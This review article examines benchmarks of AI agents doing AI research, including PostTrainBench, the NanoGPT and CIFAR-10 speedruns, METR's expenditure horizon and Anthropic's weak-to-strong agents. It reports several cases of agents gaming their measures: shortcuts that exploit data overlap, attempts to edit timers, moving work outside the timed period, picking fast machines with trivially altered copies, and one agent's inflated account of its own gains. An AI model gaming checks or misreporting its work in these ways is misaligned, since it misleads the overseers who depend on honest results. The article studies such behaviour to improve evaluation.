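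Averaging by entity may not be cheating. Statisticians do it routinely when they expect to see the same entities again, and the basic instructions ask for the lowest error without mentioning new entities. An example in those instructions lists averaging by group among the things an agent might try. The judges also count solutions that fail on the hidden data through ordinary overfitting, even if the agent didn't intend to exploit anything. The 57.1% is therefore a good measure of how often a public score would mislead someone, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents were dishonest.

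Half of the runs are less open to this objection, because their prompt told agents to reject any improvement that seemed to depend on leakage, duplication or entity overlap. With this validity rule, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped 24.4 points, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. In runs where agents took the shortcut with and without the rule, the rule made them more likely to call the method invalid (26.5% against 9.7%), but they still submitted it.

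This seems to conflict with the PostTrainBench rerun, where a few prohibitions seemed to stop the cheating, possibly because "do not train on the test data" forbids a specific act, while the validity rule asks an agent to judge its own best result. Asking for that judgement more often, by having agents label each experiment as valid or invalid, did not help. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without. More data did seem to help, except on the entity task. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to learn.

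BaitBench also provides some evidence of how reliable judge models are. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third from another company gave a similar overall rate. But on 25 deliberately difficult cases that people had also labelled, each judge matched the human label only 76% of the time. Judges that agree can still make the same mistakes, and a benchmark depends on them most in borderline cases.

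### Adding and removing tools

Cutting off the internet would stop PostTrainBench agents from downloading test answers or finished models, but it would also remove the search for data, which is a large part of the skill being tested. OWE-Bench uses a compromise that Cole and colleagues call "open book, fixed toolbox". Agents can read web pages from a snapshot dated 1 October 2026, but can't download code, data or models. One of its tasks is also a post-training task, in which agents teach a language model chess tactics. Under these rules, the score depends more on how an agent uses the supplied material and less on whether it can find a good dataset. Cole and colleagues note that a snapshot doesn't remove information the model was already trained on.

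*PACE* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes mathematical proofs, measured the effect of web access. The agent scored 70.3 without the web and 75.2 with a frozen copy of the web meant to exclude the solutions. It did best on the live web, which could include the published solutions. The increase from 70.3 to 75.2 is a fair estimate of what reading the literature adds. Any further gain from the live web could come from better reading or from finding the answer, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

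A PostTrainBench agent can use the scoring script to test several versions of its model on the target test and submit the best, so its score can reflect luck as well as skill. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points. OWE-Bench hides its final cases, and models score 18 points lower on them than on the cases they could practise on. Some of the hidden cases differ in kind from the practice cases, so the effect in PostTrainBench may well be smaller, but measuring it would require a hidden set of questions.

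The scaffold can determine whether a model appears able to do the task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7 in an open-source one, barely above the scores of the untrained base models. The choice of scaffold made almost no difference for Opus 4.5.

Liu and colleagues gave their agent a ready-made workflow that prepares data, trains the model, tests it and keeps test questions out of the training set. The agent proposes datasets, mixtures and settings, and a statistical search picks which combination to try next. On the same six tests, this raised the average score from 15.4 to 41.1 with the smaller base model and from 40.8 to 53.8 with the larger one. The workflow produces better models, but it also makes this a different test of the agent, because people have already done the engineering on which the unaided agents spent much of their ten hours.

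## The NanoGPT speedrun: replaying a record of human progress

Companies do not publish each step of how they post-train their models, so PostTrainBench can compare an agent's model only with the companies' finished models. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, keeps every record along with its code, its time and usually a description of the idea. Researchers can therefore start an agent from the best program people had on a given date and compare what it does next with what people did next.

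The model is a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants train it on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. At that level, the model is about as uncertain about each next token (a word or part of one) as someone choosing between 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants may change nearly everything else, from the model's architecture to the low-level code that runs on the GPUs. METR reviewed the contest's history in April 2026 and counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

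### How deep the human ideas were

METR's note sorts the records in two ways, with help from the coding agent Claude Code. The first is depth, or how far from obvious the idea was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Tuning a setting or making trivial use of a library | Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases |
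| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another area | Adding information about pairs of tokens to each layer |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimiser |

The other is provenance. An idea counts as invented if its core originated in the speedrun, adapted if the contributor substantially reworked something that already existed, and imported if it came straight from a paper or library.

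Muon, which arrived with the third record, is both invented and a breakthrough. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Muon takes the proposed change to each matrix of parameters and evens out its strength across directions, so that a few strong directions don't drown out the rest. If the proposed change is $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength in each direction, Muon applies something close to $UV^{\top}$ instead. To do this quickly, it repeatedly applies a polynomial

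$$p(x) = ax + bx^3 + cx^5$$

whose coefficients push every strength $x$ towards 1. Developers have since used Muon to train far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate changes, which together made training about 21 times faster. For example, the twelfth record made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch feature. Successive speedups multiply, so deeper changes account for a further factor of only about 1.5. When the changes are grouped by where their ideas came from, imported ideas account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6.

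Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research, but a third of the later records were inventions. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account from October 2025, likewise notes that many of the latest improvements had appeared only in the contest's own code.

Speedrun times alone would not have shown how important Muon was. It accounts for part of a 1.6-fold speedup in the contest, less than contestants gained by importing known techniques. Its importance became clear when people training much larger models adopted it. METR's top class depends on such adoption, so no record set in the last few weeks before the count could have qualified, whoever set it.

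By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI systems, each alongside a person. METR rates all four as shallow to moderate, and as imported or adapted. *Aster* (2026) describes how one of these systems cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by making the GPU code use memory more efficiently. It reports this gain as 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for Locus and 1.3% for Hiverge, two earlier AI systems. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

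Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR does not conclude that they do. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random will include none about a fifth of the time. The history also leaves out failed attempts, the computing power that the AI systems used and how closely people directed them. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported another AI record, in which a system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a larger percentage gain than Aster's.

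### A yardstick that models may have read

The speedrun is a demanding test because people have already found the easy improvements. An agent can't do well by repairing a deliberately poor program, as it can in many benchmarks. A full training run takes only minutes, and the work resembles a small part of what AI companies do. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report from Prime Intellect, a company that trains language models, says that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes a version of the speedrun run on one GPU for less than a day.

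But the records are public, which makes contamination likely. METR ran into this when it started agents from the twelfth record, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and then used a technique from the fourteenth. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled three later records. METR dropped these runs from its main results because knowledge of later records had probably improved the agents' performance a lot.

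Starting from an older record gives a long stretch of human progress for comparison, but the model may remember much of it. Starting from the newest record avoids this problem but leaves no later human work to compare with, and the starting program may already contain improvements made by agents. Each of the tests below either has one of these weaknesses or is designed to limit it.

The best human time also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, which adapted the speedrun to test machine-generated ideas, used 2.1 minutes as the best human time. METR's count two months later ended at 1.43 minutes.

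### From one record to the next

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the program behind one record and must match the next. They left out one step that only upgraded PyTorch. The agent works either without help or with one or more hints, which describe the human improvement in pseudocode, ordinary text or a short paper. A language model drafted the hints, and people checked and corrected them.

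The score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the starting record, $t_{i+1}$ is the time of the next human record, and $t'_{i+1}$ is the agent's time. The benchmark averages this score over all tasks. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists one record that cut the time from 204 to 188.5 seconds. An agent that started at 204 seconds and reached 200 would have recovered 4 of the 15.5 seconds, or 26%. If it reached 180, it would score 155%.

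Every task has equal weight, so matching a tiny human gain counts as much as matching a huge one. Tiny gains are also very sensitive to how runs are timed. The 21st record saved 3.5 seconds, but a new timing method then added 3.8 seconds to its time. Zhao and colleagues reran all the human programs on their own machines to make the human and agent times comparable.

The researchers tested four models from early 2025 with five search methods, in 6,840 runs of up to 20 attempts each. Without hints, no combination of model and method recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. Hints helped, but the agents often failed to make an improvement work even with a detailed description of it, so a lack of ideas was not their only problem. Making 20 separate attempts and keeping the best generally did as well as the more elaborate methods, which build on earlier attempts. In a closer look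 at o3-mini, later records tended to be harder to match.

Those models are now far behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The design is still useful because it tests agents on the same improvement with and without a description of it. An agent that succeeds only with the description can implement the idea but did not come up with it. Later tests such as InnovationEval focus on the harder condition and hide the human method completely.

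NanoGPT-Bench, from Intology, the company behind Locus, replays a longer stretch of the contest at once. According to Prime Intellect's summary, agents get about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access and recover less than 10% of five months of human progress. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because the human contestants were not working full time. METR's estimates of human effort imply roughly 90 hours a month since early 2025, or about 450 hours in five months. An agent working at the human hourly rate would have recovered around 15% in its 2.7 days, or 65 hours.

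The agents may have copied even that small gain from human records. A model without internet access may still remember the later records, as Opus 4.7 did in METR's discarded runs. If the agents did remember some of these records, their low score is even less impressive, because they recovered so little despite that advantage.

### Agents that passed the human record

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported a much better result on another track of the contest. This track counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the starting values of the parameters and a few related settings. Over two weeks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs, using some 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with the human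 record of 2,990.

People contributed a good deal to that result. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the runs, lists the best public record at the start as 3,225 steps. Other contestants lowered it while the agents were working, and the agents could read their submissions. By the end of the second main round the agents had reached about 3,040 steps, but human contestants then set a lower record. The agents beat that record in the next round by combining methods, including new ones from human contestants. One of these was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that Claude Code had come across in the first round only because a restart led it to check the public submissions again.

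Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times. Most interventions were progress checks, but some stopped agents from breaking the rules or focusing too long on one method. In an early one, staff explained that the agents should keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps. The instructions had included this from the start, but the agents had missed it.

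In a separate round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents are very good at tuning and combining methods but "need upstream human records to keep improving". The agents did beat the human record, but by building on the work of the people they were competing with.

Autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy, raises a similar question about credit. METR cites it for speeding up nanochat, his small open-source program for training a chatbot. The *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* for nanochat measures how long training takes to match the original GPT-2 on a combined score from a set of tests, and its first entry took 3.04 hours. Karpathy explained, in a passage posted by Willison (2026), that many of the improvements behind that time came from the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent working on nanochat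 therefore starts with much of the speedrun's human progress and can look for more to port. Porting an idea is useful and shows that it works in more than one program, but under METR's scheme the idea would count as imported.

### What agents found without the internet

Prime Intellect cut off internet access for its August runs. It tested 18 models in 153 runs on the track that counts training steps. The agents started at 3,290 steps and knew that a better result existed. The latest human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human claim. Opus 5 came second with 2,920, closing 53.6%.

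These percentages are the same kind of fraction as Zhao and colleagues' score, but they are not comparable with the earlier results because the task is narrower, the models are newer and Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days. The agents may also have drawn on relevant work from their training data.

The size of Fable 5's lead is uncertain too. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs for each model, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one. After 24 hours, Fable 5's run was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5's, but two runs of the same model with the same scaffold typically differed by about 54 steps at that stage. Fable 5 then ran for three times as long as Opus 5. Prime Intellect found that these two models outperformed the others whether it equalised time, experiments or output. The division between strong and weak models therefore seems reliable, but the ranking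 of models with similar results does not.

The models mostly tried the same ideas, and the stronger ones tested them better. Training the same program twice with different random seeds gives slightly different losses, so a small improvement is easy to miss or imagine. Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one run, or blamed an idea for a crash that their own code had caused. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. The best models repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after changing the program. Opus 5 beat its own best result by retuning a setting it had already explored.

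Some agents also ran small simulations before using GPU time. Kimi K3 used one to search for better coefficients for Muon's polynomial. The standard coefficients left the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, while Kimi K3's brought them all within 0.001 of 1. But the simulation tested only part of the idea. In a real training run, the loss rose slightly, from 3.2868 to 3.2890, so Kimi K3 gave up the idea.

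Kimi K3 did this in Prime Agent, a scaffold that lets a model build and keep its own tools. *Prime Agent* (2026), the paper describing the scaffold, found that models using it ran more experiments outside the supplied training program. But the scaffold's effect on the final records was small compared with the noise. Kimi K3's best result was 2,930 steps in Prime Agent and 2,974 in its maker's own scaffold, and chance alone could explain the difference. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, changing the scaffold could more than halve a model's score.

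None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, where recombining known methods works well. The human history gives some support to the idea that the models are the limit, since people working under similar rules invented new methods, including Muon. But they had two years, and most of their records didn't come from new methods either.

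### The expenditure horizon

None of these scores accounts for cost. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that does, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR first estimated the cost of improvements made by people. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. These estimates were too low for the six records where METR could check them, so it multiplied them all by 1.58. The combined evidence suggested about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 per 1%.

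METR then ran six models, each starting from the 78th record, which had a time of 85.56 seconds. When asked, none showed any knowledge of later records. Each had five days and up to $10,000 to cover both the model and the GPUs. After seeing agents try to cheat on early versions of the task, METR put the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agents couldn't edit.

An agent that times hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will appear to make progress even if all the differences are noise, a problem that also affects the CIFAR-10 speedrun. METR therefore reran each apparent new best at least 40 times, and the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 all disappeared.

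Finally, METR plotted each agent's confirmed gain against its spending and found where the curve met the human line. If $g(x)$ is the agent's percentage gain after spending $x$ dollars, the horizon $H$ is the point where

$$g(H) = \frac{H}{2500}$$

Suppose an agent gains 1.2% from its first $1,000 and nothing after that. People would need $3,000 to gain 1.2%, so the horizon is $3,000.

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest by April 2026, so even the best agent could replace only a small part of it. METR explains the flattening by comparing it to apple-picking. An agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach, and a second run adds little because the remaining fruit is too high.

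METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes made by the two best models, and the maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. These accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change kept training past the end of its schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target, which saved time on this test but would probably be of little use elsewhere. The maintainer described the agents' work overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but had a favourite change, GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying the timing of its own runs.

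The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $10,000 in human work, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 and GPT-5.5's to $9,400. If it costs $1,000, they fall to $120 and $160, putting GPT-5.5 ahead. The true cost may well be above $2,500. One of the two contestants reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion, which the estimate excludes. Spread over that person's 18 records, that time adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that METR counted for an average record in its interviews.

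METR also points out several things that the horizon doesn't measure:

- It compares people working alone with agents working alone, although a person using an agent may do better than either.
- It can make an agent look weak if other agents have already taken the gains within its reach.
- It can be misleading if a company has trained its model on the contest, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does so.
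- It stops being defined once an agent is better value than people at every budget.

The measure also assumes that human progress is steady, as it was between early 2025 and April 2026, when no single record improved the time by more than 8%. METR doubted that the rate would hold over a wider range, but it expected further gains to become more expensive. In October 2026, Brunborg reported cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds with one new approach, in which the program looks up hints based on short sequences of tokens and gives them to the model. At $2,500 per 1%, a gain of that size would be worth about $440,000, more than METR's estimate for all the human work in the contest's first two years. A straight line fitted to the previous year's small gains does not account for the chance that a person or an agent will find such an idea.

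## The CIFAR-10 speedrun: how much of a measured gain is real

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants try to train a classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes one of the fastest early programs. Jordan's project page, *cifar10-airbench*, lists a later version that takes 2.59 seconds and uses Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun. The company Hiverge then cut the time to 1.98 seconds.

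In July 2026, Fulcrum, a group developing a benchmark of AI research tasks, tested whether agents could beat the record. It gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run, tools for running code and no internet access. Fable 5 cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds. The other two models could not improve on the record, so Fulcrum started them from Jordan's program instead.

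Fulcrum calls Hiverge's 1.98 seconds the human record, which is doubtful. Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers get Nvidia and Plural backing for UK AI startup Hiverge* (2026) reports that Hiverge's product runs many AI agents in parallel to propose and test algorithms. Kahn's *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company* (2025) reports that it had found new ways to improve computer-vision algorithms. This doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the CIFAR-10 program, but Fable 5 may well have beaten another AI. Jordan's 2.59 seconds is the safer human comparison.

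### Three ways to beat the timer

While the agents were working, Fulcrum's scoring program showed a 22.0% gain for Fable 5, almost three times the final figure. A run lasts two seconds, so 1% is 20 milliseconds, and an agent can save that much in many ways without making training faster.

The largest gain that Fulcrum excluded from the best run came from doing work before timing started. A training program has to prepare its images, for example by randomly flipping and shifting them so that the model doesn't train repeatedly on identical copies. Hiverge's program does this during the timed run. Fable 5's program prepared the images for the whole run and did the calculations that set up the network's first layer beforehand, so the timed part consisted only of a prerecorded sequence of GPU operations. Fulcrum now includes this preparation in every program's time.

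Fable 5 also selected faster machines. The scoring jobs ran on cloud GPUs of slightly different speeds. The scoring program averaged repeated timings of the same code, which should have evened out the differences, but it treated two files as the same code only if they matched byte for byte. Fable 5 therefore submitted trivially different copies, each with its own average, and kept one that had run on a fast machine. One run did this for about 60 rounds. If machine speeds have a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 60 random draws will be about 2.3% faster than average, with no change to the program. Fulcrum now averages over many machines of one type.

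The smallest trick was a 60-second rest before the timed period, which saved about 9 milliseconds. In its best run, Fable 5 noticed that the first training run in each group took about 20 milliseconds less than the next three. It suspected that the GPU was slowing down as it heated up, so it added the rest to let the GPU cool. Spotting the pattern took careful reading of the data, but the rest wouldn't help anyone get a trained model sooner, because it takes far longer than the time it saves.

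Fulcrum's measurements of the best program show what the two larger tricks were worth:

| | Time (seconds) | Gain over the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge's program | 1.978 | – |
| Fable 5's program, with preparation timed | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| The same, with preparation untimed | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| The same, on selected fast machines | 1.726 | 12.7% |

On these figures, about 60% of the largest gain the program could have shown was real, compared with about 35% if we divide 7.6 by 22.0. The 22.0% seems to be an average over all five runs on the original timer, while the 7.6% is the best run's gain after the corrections. Halfway through that run, the original timer showed a gain of 13.7%. In another run, Fable 5 switched to two GPUs and reported a time of 1.1435 seconds, which would have raised the average a lot. The gap between 7.6% and 22.0% therefore doesn't measure how much of any one run's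 gain came from gaming.

The 7.6% speed-up looks reliable. The scoring program had timed each solution only 4 to 16 times, but Fulcrum timed the final one 200 times. Individual timings differed by a few tens of milliseconds, so the error in the average should be only a few milliseconds, far smaller than the 150-millisecond gain. But 7.6% was the best result of five runs, and at least one of the others achieved no real speed-up.

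### Why the agents kept going

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also tried to change what the timer measured, but less persistently. Much of Fable 5's gaming began after it had run out of better ideas. In the best run, it declared the work complete with half its tokens left. The scaffold automatically replied with an instruction to keep improving the score until the budget ran out, and Fable 5 turned to the cooling pause. The 60 rounds of machine selection and the switch to two GPUs also came right after such messages. Letting agents stop when they have finished might prevent much of this gaming, though Fulcrum did not test it.

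In its notes, Fable 5 uses the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the GPU code, so it could apparently tell these from the tricks. But it also openly lists the untimed preparation as a main technique, and Fulcrum's impression is that the model did not regard any of this as cheating.

An agent's own account can't replace an audit. At the end of the run with no real speed-up, the agent reported that it had cut the time from about 12 seconds to 1.88. The run had started at about 2.17 seconds on Fulcrum's timer, and the agent took credit for features of the Hiverge program that Fulcrum had supplied.

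Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, used a version of the contest with a 96% target and timed it with a script outside the training program, where the agents couldn't alter it. In 97 trials, with no human help after the setup, their agents cut the time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds, or 4.6%. Part of the saving came from skipping accuracy checks that the program made only for its log. This is legitimate, but it doesn't make the training itself more efficient, so even a secure timer can't show what kind of gain an agent has made. Differences in measuring conditions had almost as large an effect as the agents' work. The unmodified program took 27.3 seconds in Jordan's published timing and 26.36 in this study, a difference of 3.5%.

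### Sensitivity to the starting baseline

On the original timer, GPT-5.5 improved Jordan's program by 23.4%, Opus 4.8 by 22.9% and Fable 5 by 22.0%. On these figures alone, Fable 5 would rank last.

Fulcrum had deliberately slowed the starting program for these two models. Jordan's program only just reaches 94%, so it sometimes falls short when tested over a few trials, and in early tests agents then spent much of their time trying to repair a program that wasn't broken. To prevent this, Fulcrum lengthened the training to 10.5 epochs, or passes through the training images. Both models then shortened it to between 9 and 9.75 epochs in every run. Fulcrum attributes most of their gains to this change, though it can't explain all of them, since it removes only 7–14% of the training. Part of the measured gain therefore came from undoing the slowdown that Fulcrum had added.

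The models had memorised different parts of the contest's history, so starting them all from a simple, slow program would give some an unfair advantage. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could reproduce all of Jordan's program, and Fable 5 could reproduce Hiverge's. From a 10-second start, a model would get credit for a 74% gain by recalling Jordan's program or an 80% gain by recalling Hiverge's, without doing any research.

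Starting from the record avoids this problem, but then weaker models may all score zero. Fulcrum compromised by starting each model at the record and giving it an easier starting point if it made no progress. This gives each model a task of suitable difficulty, but the scores are no longer on a common scale. It doesn't fully remove contamination either, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may have used some of Hiverge's ideas from their training data while working on Jordan's program.

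Weak baselines mislead human researchers too. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a comparison of training methods, found that new optimisers offer smaller speed-ups than their inventors claim once the older method is tuned with equal care.

### An old idea in a new contest

Fable 5's main real improvement was progressive resizing, which means training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. Its program began with images 24 pixels square, moved to 28 after a few epochs, and finished at the full 32. An image 24 pixels square has 56% as many pixels as a full one, and one 28 pixels square has 77%, so the early steps take much less calculation. Small images also carry less information, so the training has to last a little longer. For example, a program that needs nine epochs at full size might instead use three at 24 pixels, three at 28 and four at 32. Those ten epochs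 take only about as much calculation as eight at full size.

Four of Fable 5's five runs used some form of resizing. The best program also changed how the network condenses its image data and combined some of the GPU's operations, so resizing may not account for all of the 7.6%.

Progressive resizing was already standard in speed contests on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, but it does not appear in the public history of the CIFAR-10 speedrun. People had the chance to try it. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, describes how the organisation fast.ai, which used the technique on ImageNet, also won a CIFAR-10 speed contest with the same 94% target. MosaicML's *Progressive Image Resizing*, a guide to one implementation, gives advice on using the technique with CIFAR-10, based on tests with a different network. Someone may have tried it in the speedrun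 and dropped it without leaving a record.

The idea was therefore already known, both to the model and to others. Only the working combination of resizing with the fastest known program was new. METR would count a non-obvious application from another domain as deep, but ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both test image classification, so moving a technique between them is a fairly natural step. "Moderate" and "adapted" seem the right labels.

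The other two models' logs support that judgement, since both considered progressive resizing and neither tried it. Opus 4.8 listed it as a possible speed-up in its first run, then claimed that the fastest versions of Jordan's program already did something similar, but no version does. Each training run takes only seconds, so checking would have been quick. As in Prime Intellect's NanoGPT tests, the stronger model differed from the others more in which ideas it tested properly than in which ideas it had.

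### The human work behind the result

The agents worked alone during their runs, but Fulcrum's staff did a good deal of work before and after. Beforehand, they tried several starting programs, found out which solutions each model had memorized, and adjusted a baseline that was misleading the agents. The headline result would have been wrong if they had not afterwards looked for gaming, corrected the timer, rerun the best program and worked out what each change had contributed.

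Contests open to people now involve similar work. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI challenged entrants to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that staff reproduced every record submission, and that entrants' use of AI agents made it harder to review submissions, assign credit and score results.

Sometimes building the test is most of the human contribution. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes AutoTTS, a project in which an agent wrote rules for how much computing power a model should use on each answer. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90, not counting the work researchers had already done to build a simulated environment where the agent could test thousands of rules cheaply.

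Fulcrum expects more complex tasks to require more of this kind of work. It argues that agents tend to satisfy a measure in the least impressive way they can, and that a long project has too many loopholes to close them all in advance. It therefore thinks models can already do the technical work behind a small record, but would struggle to train a frontier model from start to finish by themselves.

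*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a larger benchmark, gives this view mixed support. It asks agents to speed up 20 systems for training or running AI models, some spread over 32 processors. An agent can change almost any of the software but must submit its changes as one package. The evaluators install the package on a clean copy of the system and measure the speed from a separate job that never loads the agent's files. Each task also has a quality check, so an agent gains nothing by making a model faster but worse.

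Of 130 scored results, 86 were more than 10% faster than the starting system. Four others scored zero because they had no passing quality check, including one that had run 25% faster. Only one was rejected for breaking the rules, after the agent changed a forbidden setting in a speech model. These tasks are more complex than a two-second contest but did not fare worse, which suggests that complexity alone does not produce gaming. The 10% threshold probably helped, since a 2% gain from happening to run on a faster machine would not count. Wu and colleagues relied on a language model to look for breaches, so there may have been more.

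The preparation, however, clearly did grow. Each task needed its own workload, baseline and quality check, and for training tasks the check compares the model's loss at every step with a reference run. But people can design the separation between agent and timer once and use it for all 20 tasks. More complex tasks may therefore need more preparation without needing more repairs afterwards.

These systems are complicated, but their goal is simply to produce the same results faster. The evaluators always have a correct version for comparison. Someone training a new frontier model has no such version, and Fulcrum's argument is much more convincing there.

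## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment: a high score that did not transfer

Fulcrum's audit established that Fable 5's program was faster at the CIFAR-10 contest. It did not test whether the same changes would help with other images or a larger network, and a speed record doesn't require that. But people want to use a research method on problems other than the one where it was found. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents scored almost perfectly on a research problem. Its researchers then tried some of the agents' methods on other data and on a commercial model.

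### Weak teachers and strong students

The problem comes from alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers train models partly on human judgements of which answers are better, and those judgements get harder to make once a model can do work that people can't check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the AI that is more capable than its supervisor.

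Researchers first train the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and measure its accuracy. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct labels, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

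Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student at 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student at 79.4% scores 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had learned from correct labels, which in this example is 80% accuracy.

A student model can outperform its teacher because its earlier training already gave it much of the ability the task requires, so the labels only have to elicit that ability. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Encouraging it to make confident predictions of its own raised that to nearly 80%. But none of their methods worked consistently across settings, and recovery was especially poor for predicting which chatbot answer people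 would prefer.

### Nine agents and an evaluation server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their agents work on chat preferences. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion, small enough that each training run took under two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of model access and computing.

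Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, which held the code for the human baselines but no correct labels for the training or test data. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code that the others could copy. They could submit predictions to an evaluation server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR for each submission.

One of their methods, which scored 0.93, first searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that gives the same verdict whichever of two chat answers comes first. It then gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with this verdict. After a round of training, it adjusts the student so that its predictions are confident and don't depend on the order of the answers, then combines the predictions of 16 such students. Both the pattern search and the adjustment technique already existed, so the method would probably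 count as adapted under METR's scheme for speedrun records.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent a short, vague starting direction, such as using tools to examine a model's internals or changing the weight given to different training examples. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly ones in which the student learns from its own predictions. This team progressed more slowly and reached almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69.

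In development runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. A fixed sequence of steps hurt their results because it led them to run full experiments before doing a quick test of the assumption behind an idea. They also did much worse when they started from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

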